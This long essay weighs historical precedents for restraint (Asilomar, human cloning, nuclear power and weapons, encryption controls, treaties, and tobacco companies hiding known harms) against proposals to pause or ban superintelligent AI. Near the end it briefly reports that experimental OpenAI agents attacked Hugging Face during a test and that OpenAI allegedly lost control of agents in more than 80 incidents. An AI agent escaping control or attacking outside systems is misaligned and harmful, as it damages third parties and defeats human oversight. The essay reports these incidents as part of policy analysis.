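Korzekwa's main doubt about the three cases is that no particular person or company may have been very tempted. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which an electricity company can't sell. Vaccines that arrived two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more, since demand wasn't changing that quickly. Korzekwa can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

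Despite this doubt, the cases still provide some evidence. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments spend money to improve public health. But an AI developer that releases a better model collects the revenue itself. The cases are therefore much better evidence that societies can forgo large benefits than that a company will refuse large profits.

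### Biologists who stopped their own work

Early research on recombinant DNA comes closer to self-restraint. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The request had no legal force, but by most accounts researchers complied.

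In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work but continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. They set stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, including sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

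Grace suggests that AI developers could copy Asilomar's method by agreeing in advance which precautions to take in well-defined situations, including when to pause a line of research. The precedent is attractive, but the biologists didn't give up much. The full pause lasted about seven months, and no company yet had a product to lose. The people who asked for the delay were also leaders in the field, so they had less reason to fear being overtaken. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop before an accident when the science is uncertain, but not that they would stop for years or with billions of dollars at stake.

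Restraint on human reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a child) has lasted much longer. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments banned using the technique to make babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, but nobody there or elsewhere has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the lack of a credible human case.

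Grace finds cloning and the genetic modification of humans notable because countries with very different cultures became cautious about them without an explicit agreement, even though the technology might make those countries more competitive. The norm against modification failed once. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos that became living children, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

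Human cloning was probably easy to give up, though. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a similar success rate in humans would have meant many failed pregnancies. Most people who want children have other ways to have them. A government that cloned its best scientists to gain an advantage would have to wait more than twenty years to find out whether it had worked, whereas AI developers can get a return within months.

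### Proposals to hold back AI

Advocates of restraint on AI disagree about what should follow from this history. In the March 2026 essay, Carlsmith wants society to be able to slow or stop AI development if evidence shows that safety requires it. Carlsmith calls this "capability restraint" and says safe development depends on it, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. The familiar model is an aviation or drug regulator, which can refuse permission without building planes or making medicines.

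Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but that a pause of several decades would be much harder. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A pause would probably slow the improvement in algorithms, while AI systems that do research might speed it up. Even a pause of a few years would be valuable, because the first years of extra safety research are likely to be the most productive.

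Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an outright ban on superintelligence. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called on governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), an essay from June, explains how a ban might work. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international agreement with inspections. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence.

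Miotti thinks governments could enforce this because the industry has few suppliers. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. The data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and satellites can see them. Miotti, like Carlsmith, expects enforcement to get harder as algorithms and chips improve, but takes that as a reason to hurry.

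Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent and, in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), the recovery of the ozone layer. Both concern things that treaty writers could identify. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a law has to describe it by its traits, and the description may cover too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection to a bill from US senator Bernie Sanders, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, even by the sponsors' own account. A narrower definition would avoid that problem, but it might let developers come very close to superintelligence before the law applied.

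The proposals have reached legislatures but have not yet persuaded governments. ControlAI drafted a British bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

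### If AI is more useful than its precedents

Societies have sometimes held back technologies that looked enormously valuable. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year, and in 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to become the country's main source of electricity. These cases partly answer the objection that people gave up human cloning and radiological weapons because they hardly wanted them, whereas they want AI very much. The answer is only partial because the benefits of AI arrive sooner, and its developers can charge for them.

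Another reply is that a ban on superintelligence would still allow most useful AI. Hospitals and software companies could keep using systems that are narrower or less able to act on their own. Carlsmith thinks such systems could provide many of the benefits, but suspects the trade-off will be more painful than supporters of this approach hope.

The objection is strongest against the idea that companies will restrain themselves. Officials who earned nothing from a new nuclear power plant could refuse to license it, and an AI regulator with no stake in the profits could do the same. But a government that wants powerful AI for its own armed forces is less likely to let such a regulator act independently.

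### When restraint does harm

Critics of nuclear regulation complain instead that the restraint worked and was a mistake. *The axis of US decline*, a newsletter essay, describes what the United States might have become if it had followed a 1960s plan for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, and treats opposition to nuclear power, data centres and AI as parts of the same decline. Korzekwa, too, thinks public support for the current nuclear safety rules is gravely mistaken.

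If the critics are right, nuclear power is even stronger evidence that people can hold a technology back, since they gave up large benefits for little reason. But it also gives us less reason to expect them to hold back the right technologies, because norms and regulators respond to what frightens people, and deaths from coal smoke attract far less attention than a reactor accident.

A pause on AI could also do harm by delaying cures or protection against other disasters. Carlsmith tries to estimate when delay would be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both dangers. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight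 one gives to people alive now and to future generations. Carlsmith expects safety research to achieve that easily for at least the first few years. After that, the gains might shrink until further delay did more harm than good, so Carlsmith objects to rules that would keep a pause in place until someone had proved AI safe.

Carlsmith also worries about who gains power during a pause. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states, or one country might acquire the means to control AI everywhere. Ending a pause safely is also difficult in practice, because someone has to judge whether the next system is safe enough, and that may require access to its developer's most valuable secrets. American companies might trust an American regulator with those secrets. The United States would be much slower to trust an international body with Chinese staff, but without such a body, neither country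 could easily show the other that it was time to resume development.

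## The view that past cases tell us little about AI

Other people think AI differs so much from cigarettes, nuclear reactors or cloned sheep that neither the failures nor the successes of restraint are much of a guide to what developers will do. Few of them reject history altogether, though, and several mainly object to the cases others have picked.

### What the nuclear analogy leaves out

People most often compare AI with nuclear weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US race to develop advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks such comparisons are leading to misguided policy.

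*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the people who decide on nuclear launches with those who decide on AI releases. A US president can order a launch alone, and the head of a frontier developer can likewise make a momentous decision to release a model. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. There is also no nuclear equivalent to giving the public a powerful system that anyone can use and improve.

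The long record of nuclear weapons going unused is weak evidence that AI companies will hold back, because companies face different incentives. A president who launches invites retaliation, and holding back gives up no revenue. Developers lose sales when they withhold a model, and nobody retaliates against them for releasing one.

Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent a chief executive from approving a dangerous release alone. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that domestic governance of AI, as of nuclear weapons, is harder and more urgent than international frameworks.

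*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy object that a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, whereas AI has uses across the economy. They also point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event has created agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics overlook that researchers often use the analogy in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike.

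Past cases can serve as warnings. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that an AI developer shouldn't put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because its ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. This lesson applies as long as secrets leak from AI companies too, even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb.

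Nuclear history is also a source of concepts for AI policy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to AI, proposing that states might be deterred from seeking dominance through superintelligence if rivals could attack the infrastructure required to build it. Nuclear history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since officials in the 1940s seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body. That plan failed, so it is a precedent only for proposing international control.

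Hatz's review can't show whether the nuclear analogy leads to better policy. Hatz left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case closely or that made no recommendations about AI, so the sample favours people who already found the comparison useful. Hatz also reports that lessons from this history are limited because the nuclear age happened only once and the surviving records may be biased.

Some of the apparent difference between AI and nuclear technology may come from hindsight. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's future looks to policymakers now. People who contrast today's confusing AI industry with an orderly system of nuclear treaties and inspectors are comparing an early stage of AI with a much later stage of nuclear technology.

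### Choosing a precedent to suit the AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and partly because they differ from one another. None fits AI completely, but each might fit some kinds of AI.

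Nuclear controls worked best on physical things. Governments could monitor bomb material, weapons tests and missiles, but they couldn't take back a nuclear secret once it leaked. The end products of AI development are code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are easy to copy. Vermeer therefore thinks nuclear governance will be of limited use as a precedent for AI unless AI also depends on something physical that governments can control.

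Encryption is the cautionary case, because US export controls failed to stop it from spreading and also did damage at home. In 1979 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began talks with academics that led to an agreement on limited reviews of their research. The agreement broke down over the next two decades as banks and online businesses came to need strong encryption and felt shut out of decisions.

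There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Engineers also built weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, which left security holes that lasted for decades. In 2023, researchers found related flaws in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. A safeguard can fail to stop the people it targets while making everyone else less safe. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of AI rules that depend on controlling software or that set national security against the economy.

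Vermeer also explains why biologists observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA but later disagreed about a moratorium on editing human embryos. The earlier community was small, shared a view of the risks and could focus on technical questions. The later debate involved more people and more money, and its ethical questions were harder to settle. AI looks more like the later case. Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI would probably fail without agreement on the risks, and notes that many people who wrote or signed a 2023 call for a pause ignored it themselves. An accident that made the danger obvious might change this.

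The study ends with three possible futures instead of one best analogy:

| What AI turns out to be like | Where to look for lessons |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on physical things that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology, including an international agency |
| Low risk | The internet, where engineers and private bodies set most of the standards |
| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering, where researchers' shared norms matter most, with encryption as a warning against aggressive controls |

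This method is better than asking what AI is like in general, because it identifies the features that would make a precedent relevant. But a system may not stay in the same row. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, training a system that today requires a giant data centre will take an eighth of the computing power in two years. A safeguard modelled on nuclear controls might work at first and then fail for the same reason as the controls on encryption.

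### Whether AI belongs among harmful practices

The argument from past failures relies on practices known to have done great harm, such as smoking, whereas the worst harms from AI are still forecasts. Listing AI alongside cigarettes assumes that it is also very dangerous, which many sceptics dispute. If the danger is small, a developer that drops a costly safeguard may be correcting a mistake. US health officials relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA after the feared accidents didn't happen, and few people would call that a failure of restraint.

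Someone who starts with the opposite assumption will choose different cases. Dickinson (2026) describes a pattern running from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. Dickinson would rather rely on the common law, the general rules judges develop case by case. These examples are as selective as a list of disasters, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which past mistakes someone fears repeating.

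The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also choose different precedents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. They argue that AI has its impact when people turn better methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that there are limits to how fast each step can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

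If they are right, late action on AI would be less dangerous than pessimists think, because people would have time to see problems and respond. Those who expect rapid change reply that a highly capable AI might overcome the usual obstacles to adoption by adapting itself to each organisation and learning on the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this reply and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching. But early popularity doesn't prove that businesses will reorganise quickly, and earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies.

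Slow adoption also protects people from some dangers much better than others. It would give workers more time to find new jobs, but an attacker who wants to use AI against a power grid doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A review on the legal site Jotwell argues that the case for treating AI as normal doesn't count against laws on the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

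Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of AMI Labs, more bluntly rejects the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe. The headline of Forlini (2026) is *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to CoinGeek, LeCun has compared regulating AI with regulating jet airliners in the mid-1920s, about 15 years before the first jet flew. Nobody could have written sensible safety rules for jets then, because nobody knew how they would work or fail.

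LeCun again compared AI to jets at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, a report in Korean, quotes him as saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. This is an argument against slowing development, but it depends on safeguards and so doesn't support dropping them.

LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity couldn't appear suddenly. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know. But the exception for software weakens his argument, because AI that writes software can help build the next AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is another sceptic. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and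 says it does harm when it dominates public debate.

Advocates of restraint can reply that they want to stop only the most dangerous systems. Miotti's proposed ban covers only superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes stopping both superintelligence and general AI that matches people at nearly all tasks, and building useful tools instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, in part by slowing research and making developers more open.

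If superintelligence is as distant as LeCun thinks, a narrow ban would burden developers little for now, just as a 1925 law requiring safety certificates for jets would have had little effect until the first jet was built. But superintelligence is still hard to define, and a vague definition might also cover the research LeCun recommends into systems that understand the physical world and predict what will happen in it.

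Waiting can also make a technology harder to change. Vermeer describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma, named after a writer on technology policy. A new technology is easy to change while its risks are hard to see, but by the time the risks are clear, the technology is entrenched. The internet's designers, for example, might have made censorship harder if they had built its address system differently from the start.

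The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments can act without precise estimates. He imagines leading scientists telling the head of a US agency that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm to civilians, though they can't put a reliable number on it. Few people would want the agency to do nothing until the scientists had one. Tokson applies the same reasoning to AI, which makes past experience of deciding under uncertainty relevant even if no earlier technology resembles AI. But the example doesn't answer LeCun or Jordan, because it assumes that the scientists agree the risk is substantial.

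Pessimists can also restate their claim without assuming that AI is dangerous: if AI is as dangerous as some people fear, developers will still fail to hold back. Disagreement about the danger is then a reason to expect failure, because one developer that thinks the risk is small can lead a more worried rival to press on too, as in the two-developer example. A few confident sceptics at leading companies could have this effect whether or not they were right.

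### How to count the cases

Even people who agree that AI is dangerous need some idea of how often societies hold back dangerous technologies. A simple count is misleading because failures of restraint leave victims, lawsuits and archives, while a technology that nobody built may leave only a few old memos. Restraint is probably more common than it looks, as Maas's survey suggests.

A useful count of successful restraint would include only technologies that people could have built and had good reason to want. If engineers couldn't make something work, or nobody would have paid for it, its absence isn't evidence of restraint, even if protesters campaigned against it. Historians often have to guess whether a technology meets both conditions, since abandoning a project early prevents anyone from finding out whether it would have worked.

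The result also depends on what counts as one case. If the case is the technology, nuclear weapons are a failure of restraint, since several states built them. If each country is a separate case, the record looks much better. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have built or acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its own. How encouraging this is for AI depends on whether a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

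Cases of restraint before and after a technology's invention may not be comparable either. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. Inventors need capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, while those who copy them already have a working design and can see its benefits. If so, technologies that people never developed are a better comparison for a ban on superintelligence than for an attempt to withdraw models already in use.

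Researchers have tried to measure how well treaties work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) draws on 224 studies. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team spent ten years on the project, searching 11 databases and sorting through 24,096 records for studies that measured treaties' effects in numbers. They then pooled results from the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis, which combines separate estimates statistically.

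Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly failed to achieve their intended effects, while treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Enforcement mechanisms also seemed to help, and Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* recommends them to make treaties in other fields more effective.

This is better evidence than a list of famous failures, because Hoffman and colleagues searched for studies of treaties in general instead of picking treaties that had failed. But the world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers can measure effects only where someone has collected suitable data. A study that compares members with non-members can also miss the effect of a treaty that changes how both behave. And countries may accept strong enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case adding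 penalties to an unpopular treaty would help less than the results suggest.

The findings give reason to doubt that an international promise on AI would work if there were no penalty for breaking it. They are less discouraging about an agreement backed by sanctions, such as the one Miotti proposes, though that would be a security agreement, and security treaties have a poor record.

#### A worked example

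The way people select and group cases can drastically change the conclusion. For illustration, someone might start with even odds, 1 to 1, that developers will hold back. If each past failure is twice as likely to be found if developers will drop their safeguards as if they will keep them, then each failure halves those odds.

If four failures are independent, they halve the odds four times, from 1:1 to 1:16, which is a probability of about 6%. But all four might have the same cause, such as the lack of any authority above nations, which Bess blames for several failures of restraint. They would then count as one piece of evidence, and the odds would fall only to 1:2.

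Suppose someone searched for failures until they found four. History contains plenty of failures, so they would have found four whether or not AI developers were going to hold back. In that case, the four cases don't change the probability that developers will hold back.

| How the four failures are related | Odds of holding back | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 to 16 | about 6% |
| One shared cause, counted once | 1 to 2 | about 33% |
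| Chosen because they failed | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Pessimists cite smoking, emissions, biological weapons and war largely because restraint failed in them, so the number of cases should change our estimate of the chance that AI developers will hold back very little. The reasons for the failures could change it much more. If the cause of one failure were clearly present in AI development, that case might divide the odds of restraint by ten instead of two. A 50% chance would then fall to about 9%, which is lower than the 11% that would follow from three independent failures that each halved the odds.

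## Smoking: companies that knew of the harm

Smoking is a good test of whether knowing about a harm is enough to restrain a company that profits from it. Tobacco companies had no foreign enemy to fear, and they could have changed their product or stopped selling it. Many of their internal papers became public in the 1990s, so historians can compare what the companies told smokers with what they heard from their own scientists.

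### The promise of 1954

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Much stronger evidence came in 1950. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar men in hospital with other illnesses. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Three years later, American researchers painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed cancer.

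Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes how the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan their response. The firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, since research could also create doubt.

On 4 January 1954 the industry ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. A trial exhibit titled *Jan. 4, 1954* reproduces the text. The sponsors said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, under a scientist of national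 repute.

George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, went further that year, saying the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought or knowledge that its product harmed customers. Another Philip Morris vice president repeated the promise in 1972. The promise resembles an AI developer's promise to pause if tests show that a model is too dangerous. Its obvious weakness was that the company itself decided whether the condition had been met.

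### What the companies knew

By then, some of the industry's own scientists were worried. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman found several potential carcinogens in the smoke of the company's Camel cigarettes. In 1962 Rodgman called the evidence against smoking overwhelming, and noted that the company had not published some of its findings because they concerned carcinogens.

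The companies continued to deny the link in public. Philip Morris's chairman said on television in 1971 that the company didn't accept that cigarettes were hazardous. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. The top lawyer at one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, had called it an addictive drug in a private 1963 memo. Philip Morris didn't acknowledge the medical consensus until October 1999, when it did so on its website.

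The research body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, never acknowledged that smoking causes cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists it funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with the relationship between smoking and health. In a 1970 study sponsored by R.J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know.

Many tobacco officials in 1953 expected scientists to disprove the link, according to one of the industry's lawyers, so not everyone in the industry was necessarily lying. But they sold cigarettes for a living, which gave them a strong reason to find the remaining doubts convincing. A company whose scientists know of a harm can therefore carry on even if few of its leaders consciously ignore the evidence, because the leaders may never accept it. This could easily happen at an AI company, where the evidence of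 catastrophic risk is much less direct.

Competition explains only part of the failure. A company that stopped selling cigarettes would have lost its customers to its rivals, but the companies cooperated for more than forty years to protect sales. They could also have cooperated to warn smokers.

### How outsiders forced a change

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. By then the companies were fairly willing to give up broadcast advertising, because regulators had begun requiring stations that carried it to broadcast anti-smoking messages too, which were hurting sales. A ban also meant that no company would lose ground to a rival that kept advertising.

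Britain relied on voluntary agreements for much longer. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how the first one, in 1972, put "health hints" on cigarette packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. The industry regularly broke its agreements, and children still saw plenty of tobacco marketing after the companies promised to limit it. Britain made warnings compulsory only in 1991, after a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed. A 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based tobacco company showed that the industry knew voluntary agreements didn't work, and that it promoted them to head off binding rules and improve its access to government.

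American smokers and their families began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid them almost nothing. The companies argued that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful and that smokers had chosen to take the risk. In 1994 Mississippi avoided the second argument by suing over its own losses rather than the smokers'. It sought to recover the money it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Other states soon sued too.

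Congressional hearings led by Representative Henry Waxman that year added to the pressure. In a podcast from the Levin Center (2022), which studies legislative oversight, Phil Barnett recalls that the hearings greatly changed how the public viewed tobacco companies, and that this change later helped bring about regulation and legislation.

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, close the research council and make millions of pages of internal documents public. They could still sell cigarettes. They raised prices by 45 cents a packet that month, so smokers paid much of the settlement, although the higher price also discouraged smoking.

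According to Gilmore and colleagues, the industry's documents also helped start negotiations on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first public health treaty developed under the World Health Organization (WHO). The treaty came into force in 2005 and now has more than 180 parties, though the United States has never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. Under the official guidelines, they should reject voluntary agreements with the industry.

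The treaty's own effect is harder to establish. A 2019 study led by Steven Hoffman found no sign that it had sped up the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption. Smoking has fallen a great deal in some countries that joined, but several of them had strong tobacco policies before joining.

### What brought smoking down

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked. The share was about a third in 1980, a quarter in 1990 and 19% in 2010. It fell below 10% for the first time in 2024 and reached 9% in 2025, according to government surveys reported by Fortune (2026). Other tobacco products have offset some of this decline. The American Lung Association reports that cigarette smoking fell from 10.8% to 9.9% between 2023 and 2024, but the share of adults using any tobacco product stayed at 18.8%.

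The WHO estimated in 2025 that 19.5% of the world's adults used tobacco in 2024, down from 26.2% in 2010. Because the population grew, the number of users fell only from 1.38 billion in 2000 to about 1.2 billion. Tobacco still kills more than 8 million people a year, according to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023). *Cigarette smoking rates in US hit historic low among adults* (KTVU, 2026) cites official figures that put the US toll at more than 480,000 a year.

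Fortune attributes the American decline in smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes to smoking in public. The effect of price is the easiest to measure. In rich countries, a 10% price increase typically reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. Indoor bans protected nonsmokers and made smoking inconvenient and less normal. These causes reinforced one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

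Tobacco companies did very little on purpose to reduce the harm from smoking. They sold filtered and low-tar cigarettes as an answer to health worries, but smokers compensated by puffing harder or smoking more. Gilmore and colleagues report that the industry's programmes to discourage young people from smoking either had no effect or led more of them to smoke. Liggett, a smaller company, differed from the rest of the industry in 1997 by admitting that smoking causes cancer, but it did so as part of a legal settlement and kept selling cigarettes.

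The American pharmacy chain CVS is a better example of a company restraining itself. In 2014 it stopped selling tobacco, although it expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales. That was a real sacrifice, but it came to less than 2% of the chain's revenue, whereas Philip Morris would have had to give up most of its business. Giving up cigarettes also suited CVS because it wanted to sell more healthcare.

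Restraint imposed from outside the companies worked much better, though it took sixty years after the Surgeon General's report to bring American smoking below 10%. Governments can also undo such restraint. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the US government still collects data on tobacco use but has stopped analysing it and advising policymakers.

### How far AI companies resemble cigarette companies

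In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI companies could end up like cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet about them. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

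#### Warning in public

The tobacco companies' denials delayed regulation and kept smokers from quitting, so AI leaders' openness about risk is a real difference. Some AI companies also ask for regulation. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation.

But a warning hurts an AI company's sales less than a tobacco company's. A warning that cigarettes cause cancer gives people a reason not to buy them, whereas a warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous also suggests that it is worth having. CBS News reported that Anthropic's warnings hadn't stopped it from gaining customers, and that about 300,000 businesses used its models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused people who raised the alarm about an AI-powered cyberattack of wanting rules that would eliminate open-source models. Meta released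 such models, so LeCun also had an interest in the argument.

A company can also speak frankly about AI in general while disclosing much less about its own failures. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this resembles the tobacco companies' conduct more than Amodei's warnings do.

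Even a company that is completely open about its product's harm isn't showing restraint if it keeps making and selling the product. Philip Morris has acknowledged the medical consensus on smoking since 1999 and still sells cigarettes. Honest warnings in 1954 would probably have saved many lives by letting smokers and governments act sooner, but the company would still have relied on them to act.

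Anthropic can reply that if it stopped, less careful developers would take its place. A cigarette company could have used the same excuse, since smokers would have bought another brand. The argument is stronger for a careful AI developer if it makes the whole industry safer, for example by sharing its safety research, than if it mainly gives its rivals another competitor to chase. Amodei has admitted to being under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to Rogelberg, while saying that Anthropic does more on safety than other companies.

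#### Who gets hurt

Smoking mostly harms smokers, but it also harms the people around them. US health officials attribute about 41,000 of the country's 480,000 annual deaths from smoking to second-hand smoke. According to the European Environment Agency, the tobacco industry influenced research on second-hand smoke from the 1970s, much as it had influenced research on smoking in the 1950s.

Some harms from AI also fall on users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, while others fall on people who never chose to use the product. During a test in July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

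Customers are less likely to restrain AI companies than tobacco companies. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer has a personal reason to quit, but an OpenAI customer loses nothing when an agent breaks into someone else's computers. However, an AI company can't argue that those victims accepted the risk, a defense that protected tobacco companies in court for forty years.

#### Whether executives share the danger

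A tobacco executive could refuse to smoke and still profit from people who did. If AI caused a global catastrophe, its developers and their families would suffer too, which gives them a reason for caution that tobacco executives did not have.

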